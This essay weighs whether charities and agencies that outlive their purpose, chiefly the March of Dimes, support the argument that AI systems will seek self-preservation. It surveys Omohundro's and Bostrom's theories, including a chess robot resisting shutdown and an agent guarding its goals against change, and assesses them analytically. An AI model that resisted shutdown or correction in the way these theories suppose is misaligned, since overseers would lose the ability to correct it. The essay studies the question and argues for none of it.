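# Organizations that outlive their purpose as an analogy for AI self-preservation

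## The argument from organizations to AI

Some charities, campaigns and public agencies keep working long after they have achieved the goals they were founded for. The best-known case is the March of Dimes, an American charity founded as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to raise money against polio. It stayed open after the Salk vaccine ended polio as a threatening disease, and by 1967 it was concentrating on research into birth defects and their treatment, according to Banton and Sills's encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Associations*.

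From cases like this it is a short step to a general moral: anything that pursues goals will come to pursue its own survival, artificial intelligence (AI) included. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Organizations that people set up for an end commonly continue after reaching it.
2. They continue because pursuing goals leads an entity to acquire a goal of keeping itself going.
3. AI systems resemble organizations in the respects that produce this result.

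Therefore, AI systems will tend to acquire a goal of keeping themselves going.

Counting can establish premise 1, but it cannot by itself establish premise 2, which is about causes, because an organization can last without aiming to. A charity may stay open because a bequest pays its rent, and an agency may survive because no legislator has bothered to repeal its statute. Premise 3 depends on premise 2, because nobody can check whether AI systems share what makes organizations persist until someone has worked out what that is.

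An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Its *final goals* are those it pursues for their own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are those it pursues only because they help with something else. A hiker might have the final goal of reaching a summit and the instrumental goal of carrying a full water bottle. A *self-maintenance goal* is a goal of continuing to exist and operate, and it can be final or instrumental. A museum that builds an endowment so that its paintings stay on view has an instrumental self-maintenance goal. A club whose officers would keep it going with no members and nothing to do has, in effect, a final one.

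*Mission completion* is the point at which an entity achieves the purpose people set it up for, as a bridge-building committee does when the bridge opens. A committee that runs out of money, or whose river dries up, has not completed its mission, even if it closes.

Sociologists use the term *goal displacement* for the process in which members come to treat means, such as the rules or the organization itself, as ends. For example, a clerk might reject a valid claim because the form is in the wrong ink. Banton and Sills give the example of union leaders who turn their efforts toward keeping their posts because they are reluctant to lose their income and status and return to the workbench. *Goal succession* is the adoption of a new goal after an organization has reached its old one or the old one has lost its relevance, as when the polio charity took up birth defects. The sociologist Peter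 Blau, whom they quote, thought that an organization that has met its objectives has to find others to provide incentives for its members and to justify its existence. This comes close to premise 2, but neither of those needs follows from pursuing a goal as such.

### The standard case for AI self-preservation

The usual argument that AI systems will protect themselves comes from the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) and does not rest on organizations. He argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its builders take special precautions. The robot picks whatever actions it expects to serve its goal of playing chess, and it can't play if it is off or in pieces. So it ranks actions that would let someone switch it off very low, and it acts to prevent that outcome. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) added that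 neither the particular goal nor the architecture matters, since neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms are all subject to the same pressures. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, though very smart people went on disputing it.

Bostrom (2012) makes the point more generally and more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could act to further that goal later if it still exists. That gives it an instrumental reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The broader thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, including self-preservation.

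Bostrom also describes *goal-content integrity*, an agent's instrumental interest in keeping its final goals unchanged. An agent that wants to maximize paperclips has reason to stop a programmer from making it want to minimize them, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom regards this interest as in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can duplicate itself exactly, and losing one copy may matter little to an agent if another copy keeps its goals.

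Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many other aims. The same caution applies to premise 2, where "acquire a goal" could mean either that an agent works out that survival is useful or that it comes to want survival.

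In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the case in light of current training methods. Their main reason for expecting self-preservation is still the instrumental one, but they also describe other routes. A developer might install the goal on purpose, either to see AI replace humanity or just to make a more human-like companion. A system that learns by imitating people might pick it up from them. A self-maintenance goal learned from human writing would not support premise 2 of the argument from organizations, because goal pursuit would not have produced it.

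Philosophers have since disputed how much the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices would be rational for agents whose desires were assigned at random. Among other biases, he found that rationality favoured leaving less to chance and keeping one's desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats staying alive as a way of keeping some power to act. He finds an element of truth in the claim that power serves most final goals, but he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. On his analysis, the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than about agents without one, such as most charities.

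### Three claims in one

The claim that goal-seekers protect themselves can mean that they do so before achieving their goal, that they do so afterward, or that they do so reliably rather than occasionally. Each version needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept the first while doubting the other two.

| Claim | Evidence from organizations | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
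| Self-protection while the goal is unfinished | What bodies under threat do when they still have work left, and the reasons their leaders give | Trials that threaten shutdown in mid-task, compared with trials in which shutdown would cost the task nothing |
| Self-protection after mission completion | What bodies do once they have reached their end, and who presses for them to continue | Trials in which the system has finished, has clear information that it has finished, and then faces shutdown |
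| Reliability | Closure rates across whole populations, including the bodies nobody remembers | Rates over many runs, many systems and differently worded instructions |

The standard theory of AI self-preservation concerns agents whose goals are unfinished. Omohundro's chess robot always has another game to play, and one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely, can never finish. Tarsney repeats a more ordinary example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. That robot has a reason to last until the coffee arrives, but whether it has any reason to last longer is a separate question. The March of Dimes, the stock example from organizations, shows what happens after a goal is completed. It could support the theory only with the extra premise that the same cause operates before and after completion.

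A single case cannot show that organizations reliably outlive their purpose. Banton and Sills observe that organizations rarely achieve their objectives in a clear-cut way, and that few researchers have studied what happens when they do. They also mention that the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which worked against British rule in the American colonies, dissolved once the Revolution and the Continental Congress had achieved the groups' purpose. Such cases are easy to overlook because dissolved organizations no longer appeal to the public for funds.

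A fair count therefore starts from every organization that was open at some date, including those that have since closed. The usual measure is the *termination hazard*, the chance that an organization open at the start of a year closes during it. If 100 agencies are open on 1 January and 3 of them close by 31 December, the hazard is 3 percent. At a steady 3 percent, about 54 of the 100 would still be open after twenty years, so the existence of many old agencies doesn't prove that any of them worked to survive. A hazard that stayed flat just after organizations completed their missions would be better evidence for premise 1, and a steep rise at that point would count against it.

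An organization's survival is also evidence of different things under different rules. An ordinary agency may continue if nobody acts. A *sunset clause* is a provision that ends a law, agency or programme on a set date unless someone renews it. An agency with a ten-year sunset clause reaches its eleventh year only if the legislature votes to keep it. Its survival is then evidence that somebody wanted it to continue, though this may have been the people who benefit from it rather than its own staff.

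### What an argument from analogy needs

Even if the evidence on organizations supported premises 1 and 2, the step to AI would still be an argument from analogy. Philosophers of science have set standards for such arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys. An argument from analogy extends a feature of a source, here organizations, to a target, here AI systems. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between the two the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features that the source has and the target may or may not have.

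People set up charities and train AI systems for a purpose, so this similarity is part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the fact that a charity has employees with salaries to lose, while an AI model has none. Whether an AI system comes to treat its own continuation as an end is the disputed question, and it belongs to the neutral analogy.

Counting similarities between organizations and AI systems will not settle whether conclusions about one apply to the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. That similarity is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups, as swans of one colour commonly do.

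Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped the later discussion, held that the feature an argument carries over from the source must be causally connected there to the features that the source and target share. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kinds of causes operate in the target. She added that the argument fails if the target turns out to lack something essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat from the flow of fluids. On Hesse's view, they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

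Her standard may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, without knowing of a cause that connected the twelve properties to this one. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is less strict. It requires a clear causal, mathematical or functional connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

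For organizations and AI, the two accounts require much the same thing, because premise 2 makes a causal claim. The features that AI systems share with organizations must be the ones that make organizations persist. If charities persist because they pursue goals, AI systems that pursue goals share the cause. But if charities persist because their staff want to keep their jobs, AI systems don't share it, however closely they resemble charities in other ways.

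A distinction in Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) suggests that organizations and AI systems may differ in their materials. Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact, like a bed. Its makers and users impose its ends, but its materials keep their own natures, so the wood of a bed can still rot or burn. Founders impose an end on an organization in a similar way, but an organization is made of people, who bring their own purposes to work, whereas silicon has none. Language models are a harder case because they are made partly from human writing.

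Some similarities count against the conclusion. The microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes can make life on Mars seem more plausible, but the cold that the two places share hinders life. Similarly, organizations and AI systems both commonly answer to people who can shut them down, which is a reason to expect fewer of them to survive.

A defender of the argument could try to do without the comparison. If premise 2 is true as written, of any entity that pursues goals, then it already covers goal-pursuing AI systems and premise 3 is unnecessary. Aristotle described this pattern as the argument from example, in which known cases support a general rule that is then applied to a new case. This version is hard to defend, because a few charities would have to support a law about every possible goal-seeker. A more modest defender might claim only that the organizations make the idea worth investigating.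 Analogies often establish that much, but the conclusion that AI systems *will tend* to acquire self-maintenance goals needs stronger support.

Goal succession is a problem for the comparison. The polio charity changed its goal and kept operating. Bostrom's software agent has more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any one copy of itself, so under the same pressure it would have reason to give up the copy and keep the goal.

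## The March of Dimes and other organizations that took up new goals

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to "lead, direct, and unify" the fight against polio, and chose his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, to run it. O'Connor built a national headquarters and 3,100 county chapters. The foundation paid for virus research, trained physical therapists and doctors, and helped polio patients with their medical bills. Tens of millions of people gave it small donations. "March of Dimes" was at first only the name of its yearly fundraising campaign. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on documents in the foundation's archives.

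### Planning for a second mission

When Jonas Salk, one of the foundation's grantees, began work on a polio vaccine in 1951, O'Connor concluded that the foundation would eventually finish its job. Over lunch that year with Melvin Glasser, an administrator and child-welfare activist, he compared himself to the head of General Motors: "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete." O'Connor knew Glasser from the American Red Cross, which he had also headed. He invited Glasser to take charge of worrying about the foundation's future, and Glasser joined the staff in 1953.

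Glasser started by considering what the foundation was good at and what the public would fund. In early 1954 Gallup asked a national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, which other health problems they thought important, and how much they might give to programmes other than polio. Gallup also surveyed chapter leaders and volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it.

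According to the results, no other voluntary health organization in the country was as strong as the March of Dimes, and it could probably expand into other fields if it kept its middle-class volunteers and its system of local chapters under a national headquarters. O'Connor took this as a reason to carry on. He said that closing an organization with so much experience, talent and popularity would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

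Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for judging possible new causes. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people in every region and at every level of society, which would suit a charity that depended on small gifts. He also compiled statistics on disease and disability, looking especially for problems that national agencies were neglecting. He found 16 areas that needed urgent attention, including birth defects, juvenile delinquency and alcoholism.

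The planning slowed for 18 months while Glasser helped direct the field trial of Salk's vaccine. About 1.8 million schoolchildren took part, according to a history by David Rose, of the March of Dimes archives. The announcement that the vaccine was safe and effective came on 12 April 1955.

By the end of that year Glasser had a short list of four causes: geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. In November 1956 he met in the Bahamas with O'Connor, executive director Raymond Barrows and medical director Thomas Rivers, who had designed the virus research programme, to choose among them. Glasser thought geriatrics was a huge public health concern, but O'Connor objected that the public saw it as welfare, that the chapters would find it dull and that it offered no clear line of research. Mental health would have given volunteers little useful work, because so little was known about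 how to promote it, and the stigma of mental illness would have made fundraising hard.

Arthritis and birth defects looked more promising. Both crippled children, as polio did, and patients needed similar rehabilitation. Rivers also told the others that a virus might cause arthritis, in which case the foundation could apply its virus research to the disease.

O'Connor announced the new programme on 22 July 1958 at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. The organization, now called simply the National Foundation, would continue its work on polio and add research on arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. He described it as a "flexible force" that could take up health problems as they arose. Later accounts often simplify this, as Rose's history does when it gives the new mission as the prevention of birth defects and leaves out arthritis.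 The omission matters because the new mission was too broad for any single discovery to complete it in the way a vaccine could complete the original one.

### Ten years of falling income

But the public thought that polio was over and that the foundation's work was too. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years, and did not return to that level until the 1980s. Baghdady and Maddock's figures are not adjusted for inflation, so they overstate the recovery. American consumer prices rose roughly eightfold between 1954 and 2008, so the $244 million in annual revenue they report for 2008 would have bought about half as much as the 1954 contributions.

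The foundation lost donors before polio was gone. New cases in the United States fell below 1,000 a year only by 1962, according to Time, and patients from earlier epidemics still needed care. By 1959 the foundation's chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating those patients. O'Connor had pledged that the expanded programme would keep paying for their care, but he ended the aid in 1960. He spent the next several years paying off the debt by moving money from chapters with surpluses to chapters with deficits.

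Headquarters also merged chapters to save money. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected. To help pay for the new programme, O'Connor now required chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a central research fund.

Two people O'Connor hired helped put the new mission into practice. William Clark, a rheumatologist, proposed a network of treatment centres where doctors from several specialties would look after each patient together. By late 1964 the foundation was supporting 27 centres for arthritis and 51 for birth defects. Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist well known for her method of scoring the health of newborn babies, joined in 1959. The journalism scholar Gerl found that Apgar came to help manage a $6.1 million research agenda and soon became the foundation's popular spokesperson.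 The public she addressed knew little about children with birth defects, whom families usually kept at home or in institutions.

The foundation gave up its arthritis programme in 1964. By then its leaders were confident that polio was under control, so birth defects remained its main cause. The 1965 campaign brought the first rise in contributions in ten years.

The organization changed its name later still, but the date is uncertain. Baghdady and Maddock write that the National Foundation became the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation in 1976, but a chart in the same article gives 1979. A paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *White House Conference on Maternal/Child Health* file uses the intermediate name "The National Foundation-March of Dimes", which would fit either year. In either case, the organization took the new name more than a decade after it narrowed its mission.

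In the 1970s the foundation took on another goal, reducing premature birth, and in 2003 it launched a national campaign to cut the rate by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the foundation extended the campaign to 2020. Nothing in sight would bring this campaign as close to completion as a vaccine brought the campaign against polio.

The March of Dimes still struggled financially after it took up its second mission. According to The NonProfit Times' 2017 report *March Of Dimes Grappling As 80th Birthday Approaches*, its annual revenue fell from $219 million in 2012 to $172 million in 2016, and it ran a deficit in each of those years. In 2017 it cut more than 100 jobs, put its headquarters up for sale and hired outside firms to help create a story about why the organization exists.

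### Self-perpetuation or a sensible use of skills

This history can be read as a case of self-perpetuation. O'Connor began to worry about a successor to polio four years before anyone knew that the vaccine worked. He was worried that his organization would become obsolete, and had no neglected disease in mind. The surveys measured the foundation's strength and its supporters' loyalty before Glasser compiled his figures on unmet needs. Some of the criteria tested how well a disease would suit the existing fundraising methods, and geriatrics failed partly on those grounds. If keeping the foundation open had become the leaders' goal, and diseases a means to it, this was goal displacement as well as goal succession.

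O'Connor's stated reasons support a kinder reading. He thought the country would lose valuable scientific knowledge and community ties if the foundation disbanded. At the Bahamas meeting he also said it had obligations to the American people to finish its work on polio and to expand virus research and professional education. Choosing a cause to fit one's skills isn't suspicious in itself. A foundation that knew how to organize virus research could do more about arthritis, if a virus did cause it, than about juvenile delinquency. Even the fundraising criteria are defensible, because research needs funding.

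Defenders can also point to results. A timeline by the March of Dimes (2004) credits the foundation with funding the first successful bone marrow transplant to correct a birth defect, in 1968, and lists research in 1985 that led to the use of surfactant to help babies with respiratory distress. These are the foundation's own claims, and they can't show what other charities would have done with the same money. Still, they make it hard to call the second mission a pretext.

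One way to choose between the readings is to look at what O'Connor did when someone else could do the work, which happened twice with arthritis. Before the 1958 announcement, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation twice approached him about a merger, and the two organizations at first agreed to join forces. But the arthritis foundation's chapters refused to back their national officials and voted to stay separate, citing differences in structure and methods. They asked O'Connor to put off entering the field for a year so the two sides could keep talking.

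O'Connor went ahead anyway. He replied that plenty of work on arthritis remained to be done, and said, "Individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations." This is a fair point about patients' interests, but he might also have said it to keep his organization busy. His willingness to merge is some evidence against that motive, although his refusal to wait makes it somewhat more plausible. The arthritis chapters, whose mission was nowhere near complete, defended their separate existence most stubbornly in this episode.

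In 1963 the American Rheumatism Association, the parent body of the existing arthritis foundation, proposed a single national arthritis agency because it feared that two rivals would confuse the public and duplicate each other's work. O'Connor said he would give up his arthritis programme if the proper agency could be created. The following year the existing foundation became the Arthritis Foundation, with Clark as its president, and O'Connor handed his arthritis work over to it.

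Someone who cared only about the size of his organization would probably have kept the arthritis programme. But giving it up was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because the National Foundation was short of money, arthritis had not attracted donors, and birth defects still gave the staff and volunteers something to do. The decision did not put the foundation's survival at risk, so we can't tell from it whether O'Connor would have closed the foundation if another body had been better placed to do all of its work.

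The two readings also have more in common than they seem to. O'Connor appears to have decided that the foundation should continue before he knew what it would do. A leader who wanted the organization to survive for its own sake would have done this, and so would one who sincerely believed that its skills were scarce. If O'Connor meant what he said, the foundation's survival was an instrumental goal that served public health in general, and he had in effect widened Roosevelt's founding mission.

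The organization's officers have continued to describe its history in these wider terms. In Associations Now's *Birth Defect Prevention Month Continues Group's Evolution* (2020), its chief medical officer, Rahul Gupta, presented the work on premature birth as a continuation of the work on polio, because both conditions kill some children and leave others with long-term disabilities. Many other problems in child health have the same effects, so the similarity is weak evidence that the founders had anything beyond polio in mind. An older page on the March of Dimes website introduced the turn to birth defects more bluntly, with the words "Its original mission accomplished".

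### Whose decision it was

Four men chose the new causes at a meeting in the Bahamas. O'Connor had commissioned the planning. He headed the organization for more than thirty years, and Baghdady and Maddock call him an autocratic leader. Chapter leaders, volunteers and members of the public had answered the researchers' questions, but their real power was that they could later stop giving money or time, and many did. Polio patients, who depended most directly on the old mission, lost their aid two years after the new one began.

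In *The volunteers, means and ends in a national organization*, the sociologist Sills (1957) predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to achieving its main goal. He argued, in a passage that Banton and Sills reprint, that its volunteers had already done much to turn it into something other than an association with a single special purpose. He was only partly right. Many volunteers left once the purpose changed, but hundreds of chapters pooled their scarce funds to set up the new treatment centres, and chapters led the fundraising for the Salk Institute, the research centre that the foundation helped to build in California.

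Sills's book was probably a product of the foundation's own planning. The library catalogue lists Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research as its corporate author and calls it a report. According to a notice of the book, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Volunteers*, the bureau and the Gallup institute supported the study. Glasser had enlisted both in 1954. The connection is an inference, though a strong one, and it affects how much the prediction counts as evidence. The book appeared after the Bahamas meeting and a year before the public announcement, so Sills may well have known that the leaders intended to continue.

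### Four other associations

Sills later compared four other American associations that had to adapt when conditions changed. He counted two as unsuccessful: the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, and the Townsend Organization, which campaigned for old-age pensions. He counted the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) and the American Red Cross as successful.

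| Association | Original goal | What changed | New or added goals | Result | Mission complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCTU | Encourage abstinence, especially among poorer people | The middle class grew more tolerant of drinking | Express moral indignation and censure the new middle class | Same size, but with members from lower social classes; "in retreat" | No; it lost relevance |
| Townsend Organization | National pensions for the aged, to relieve economic dislocation | The Depression ended and private pension plans appeared | Recreation for the aged; retail sales to maintain the organization | Recruiting failed and membership fell sharply | No; it lost relevance |
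| YMCA | Improve the spiritual, mental and social condition of young men | Society became more secular and ideas about character changed | More social and athletic activities, less evangelism | Broader membership and professional leaders | No; the goal had no end point |
| American Red Cross | Relieve suffering in wars and other calamities | The world wars ended and government took on more disaster relief | Public health work and a blood donor programme | Greater size and influence | Only in part; its wartime tasks ended |

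None of the four had clearly completed its mission. Sills described them as organizations whose goals had become irrelevant or unobtainable. The Red Cross comes closest, because the end of each world war left it with a structure too large for disaster relief alone, but its founders had set it up to deal with calamities in general, and those continued. The WCTU's case is closer to failure, since the drinking it opposed had become more respectable. Of the five associations that took up new goals, only the March of Dimes had achieved what its founders set out to do.

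Sills warned that his evidence was too fragmentary to establish when associations adapt. The four cases suggest that choosing a new goal close to the old one does not guarantee success. The YMCA had offered physical education before it turned further toward athletics, and the Red Cross had cared for wounded soldiers before it collected blood. But the WCTU still declined, although its new goal was at least as close to its old one.

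Complete changes of mission may be unusual. Kirsten Grønbjerg, a scholar of philanthropy whom The NonProfit Times interviewed about the March of Dimes, thought charities more commonly make smaller changes, as groups founded in response to AIDS did when treatment improved. A charity's staff, programmes and donors are tied to its mission, and changing the mission puts those ties at risk. In her view, a significant change is almost like starting a new organization. Donations to the March of Dimes fell for ten years after the Salk vaccine, which fits that description well.

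Of the four organizations Sills compared, the Townsend Organization is the only one for which he listed keeping the organization going as a new goal. Its members had campaigned for a national pension, and it ended up relying on retail sales to stay open. It was also the only one of the four whose membership fell sharply.

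## How often organizations end, and whether they end when their work is done

Much of the evidence on how often public organizations end comes from the United States, where the official *United States Government Manual* lists federal agencies and, in an appendix, those abolished since 1933. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) tested the common opinion that such agencies hardly ever die. He found that about 15 percent of the federal organizations that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973. If the same fraction *h* of the remaining organizations closed each year, then (1 − *h*)^50 = 0.85, which makes the termination hazard about 0.3 percent a year.

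Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different result. He found that 251 of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, and other scholars have repeated the figure, but 251 is 59 percent of 426. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of his article, gives the correct percentage but doesn't mention the discrepancy.

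An agency founded in 1990 had only a few years in which to close, so a yearly closure rate based on Lewis's total has to account for how long each agency was open. His 426 agencies were open for a total of 6,550 agency-years, counting one for each calendar year that an agency was open. Dividing 251 closures by 6,550 gives about 3.8 percent a year. (A rougher method, which assumes that the government founded agencies at an even pace, gives slightly more than 4 percent.) This is about twelve times Kaufman's rate of 0.3 percent. Half of a group of agencies would be gone in eighteen years at Lewis's rate, compared with about two centuries at Kaufman's.

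### Why the two counts disagree

Kaufman counted only agencies that existed on one of two dates, so he missed any that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. Lewis objected that this tilts the sample toward durable agencies. The organizations of 1923 had also already survived their early years. They mostly carried out core functions of the state, which governments seldom drop, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". He also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a cabinet department.

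Later writers report his basic figure differently. Boin and his co-authors give 15 percent, Lewis gives 27 terminations among 421 agencies, and *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) gives 27 percent. The differences can be explained if 27 is the number of terminations. Scholars usually give the number of organizations in 1923 as 175, and 27 is 15 percent of that. The 421 apparently includes organizations founded after 1923, and "27 percent" looks like the number of terminations miscopied as a percentage.

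Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. According to Glor, Kaufman insisted that an organization and all its parts had to disappear. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it outright or if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work.

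This choice of definition can change the result by a factor of several. The political scientists Peters and Hogwood, whose figures Glor reports, recorded 2,245 changes to federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Of these, 14 percent were outright terminations and 49 percent were successions, in which one organization replaced another. If both count as endings, fewer than a quarter of endings were outright terminations. If Lewis's closures divided the same way, which is only a guess, the annual risk of outright termination would be a little under 1 percent, and most of the gap between his figure and Kaufman's would disappear.

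In a more extreme case, the British colony known as the Canadas abolished all 17 of its government departments in 1867, when it joined with two other colonies to form the Dominion of Canada. Glor counts this as a mortality of 100 percent, but the new government re-created all the departments except one, which went to the provinces, and kept the entire staff.

Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on, and usually transfers a closed agency's work to another agency. These agencies end before their purpose does, unlike the March of Dimes, which outlived its purpose. A high death rate of this kind shows that agencies aren't immortal, but not that they close when their work is done, because another agency is still doing the work.

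### When agencies close, and why

Three later counts fall between Kaufman's and Lewis's. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed Lewis's agencies after removing the temporary ones and a few that did not belong. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed the 63 New Deal organizations that Franklin Roosevelt's government created in its first term, from 1933 to 1936. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 agencies that the government's manual had listed as independent for at least a year. Except for Kaufman's, the yearly hazards in the table are closures divided by agency-years.

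| Count | Organizations | Closed | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Open in 1923, checked in 1973 | About 15% | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142, from 1933 to 2011 | 74 (52%) | 1.5% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal | 63 founded 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 founded 1946–97, none temporary | 227 (57%) | 3.6% |
| Lewis | 426 founded 1946–97 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |

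An average hazard doesn't show how the risk of closure changes with age. The economist Anthony Downs had claimed that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, which would make the first year the most dangerous. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the risk to rise at first and then fall. Politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare events such as scandals and disasters, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they have reason to wait. Hardly anyone knows enough about a new agency to close it. After some years, the bad agencies have been exposed, and one that has gone a long time without a serious failure looks safe.

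On this reasoning, the hazard should start near zero, rise to a single peak and then decline. In the data, it peaked about five years after an agency's creation. There was a smaller rise at 28 years, but few agencies in the sample were that old. The early peak is another reason Kaufman's figure was low, since most of his organizations were well past it. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the budget deficit was high. They had predicted this because closing an agency costs money, although politicians who want to abolish one nearly always promise savings.

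In their theory, politicians close an agency either because it has strayed from what its creators wanted or because it does its job badly or in an outdated way. The theory doesn't cover an agency that does its job well and finishes it. Their list of the main causes of termination in earlier research also omits this case and includes only failure, political opposition and competition for scarce resources.

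Lewis's results are mostly about political opposition. An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The hazard more than tripled when one party controlled the presidency and Congress and the other had controlled both at the agency's founding. Republicans had promised to abolish the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, before they won Congress in 1994. The bureau closed within three months of their cutting off its funding, and more than 1,200 jobs were lost. Closures like this are in effect the result of elections, so they don't show whether an agency had finished its work.

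The March of Dimes survived by finding a new goal. Boin, Kofman and colleagues tested whether revising their missions also helped government agencies last longer. They recorded every purpose that the 142 independent agencies added to or removed from their entries in the government's manual. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, and 13 changed them at least 20 times. Overall, adding purposes, removing them or leaving them unchanged had no significant effect on survival.

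The timing of a mission change did matter. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about 7.4 times the hazard of termination, and those that changed it two years before had about 4.1 times. Agencies that waited until two years after the law had a much lower hazard. The researchers suggest that changing a mission nobody has questioned attracts attention and gives the impression that something is wrong, so agencies are safest if they wait for orders.

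But the researchers could identify a change as "proactive" only because a new law followed it. If legislators were already unhappy with an agency, its leaders might have rewritten the mission to appease them, and the same unhappiness could then have led to both the law and the closure. The result is therefore weak evidence that changing goals is dangerous, and better evidence that new goals don't reliably save an organization. Even that evidence is limited, because an agency's entry in a manual can change while its work stays much the same, and because charities can take up a new disease without permission from Congress.

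### Charities, trade associations and international bodies

Glor tried to find normal death rates for organizations of every kind. She collected 33 studies and kept 21 that covered whole and reasonably typical populations. The highest average death rate was in the public sector, in the American federal government, although she had expected it to be among private companies. This ranking depends heavily on how she calculated it. She divided the share of organizations that closed by the number of years the study covered, which gives Carpenter and Lewis's agencies a death rate of 1.12 percent a year. Dividing the number of closures by the total number of years the agencies were open gives 3.6 percent, because most of them were open for only part of the period. She also dropped a large set of Bavarian businesses with a high death rate.

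The individual studies she gathered are more informative than the ranking. In West Germany, and then reunited Germany, 140 federal agencies opened between 1949 and 2006 and only 22 closed, so the American figures evidently don't apply to governments in general. Over 83 years, 10.6 percent of American trade associations disbanded, or 32.7 percent counting those that merged, turned into something else or vanished from the record. Voluntary social service organizations in Toronto were most likely to end at age five, as Lewis's agencies were, although the researchers studied only organizations that had recently changed.

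These counts don't separate successes from failures. A trade association that disbands because it won the law it wanted is counted the same as one whose members stopped paying dues.

Governments also create organizations jointly, by treaty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of those created since 1815 had died, although theorists of every school consider them durable. In *What Kills International Organizations?* she identifies external shocks as a leading factor. A war or a financial crisis can end an organization at any stage of its work, so these deaths too are mostly poor evidence of what happens to organizations after they succeed.

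The political scientist Julia Gray reported in 2018 that only about half of international economic organizations were functioning. The rest were either dead or "zombies", her term for organizations that continue to operate without making much progress toward their goals. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues more broadly that classing international organizations as existing or not existing misses much of what happens to them. A study of closures would count a zombie as a survivor, but the zombie may survive only because its member states find it easier to pay a small subscription than to negotiate an end.

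### Groups that closed after they won

Some organizations close when they complete their missions, as the Committees of Correspondence of the American Revolution did. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, founded in 1918, campaigned against the constitutional ban on alcohol. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed the ban on 5 December 1933, and the association disbanded by the end of the year. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, achieved its goal in June 2015, when the Supreme Court required every state to allow it. The group closed in early 2016.

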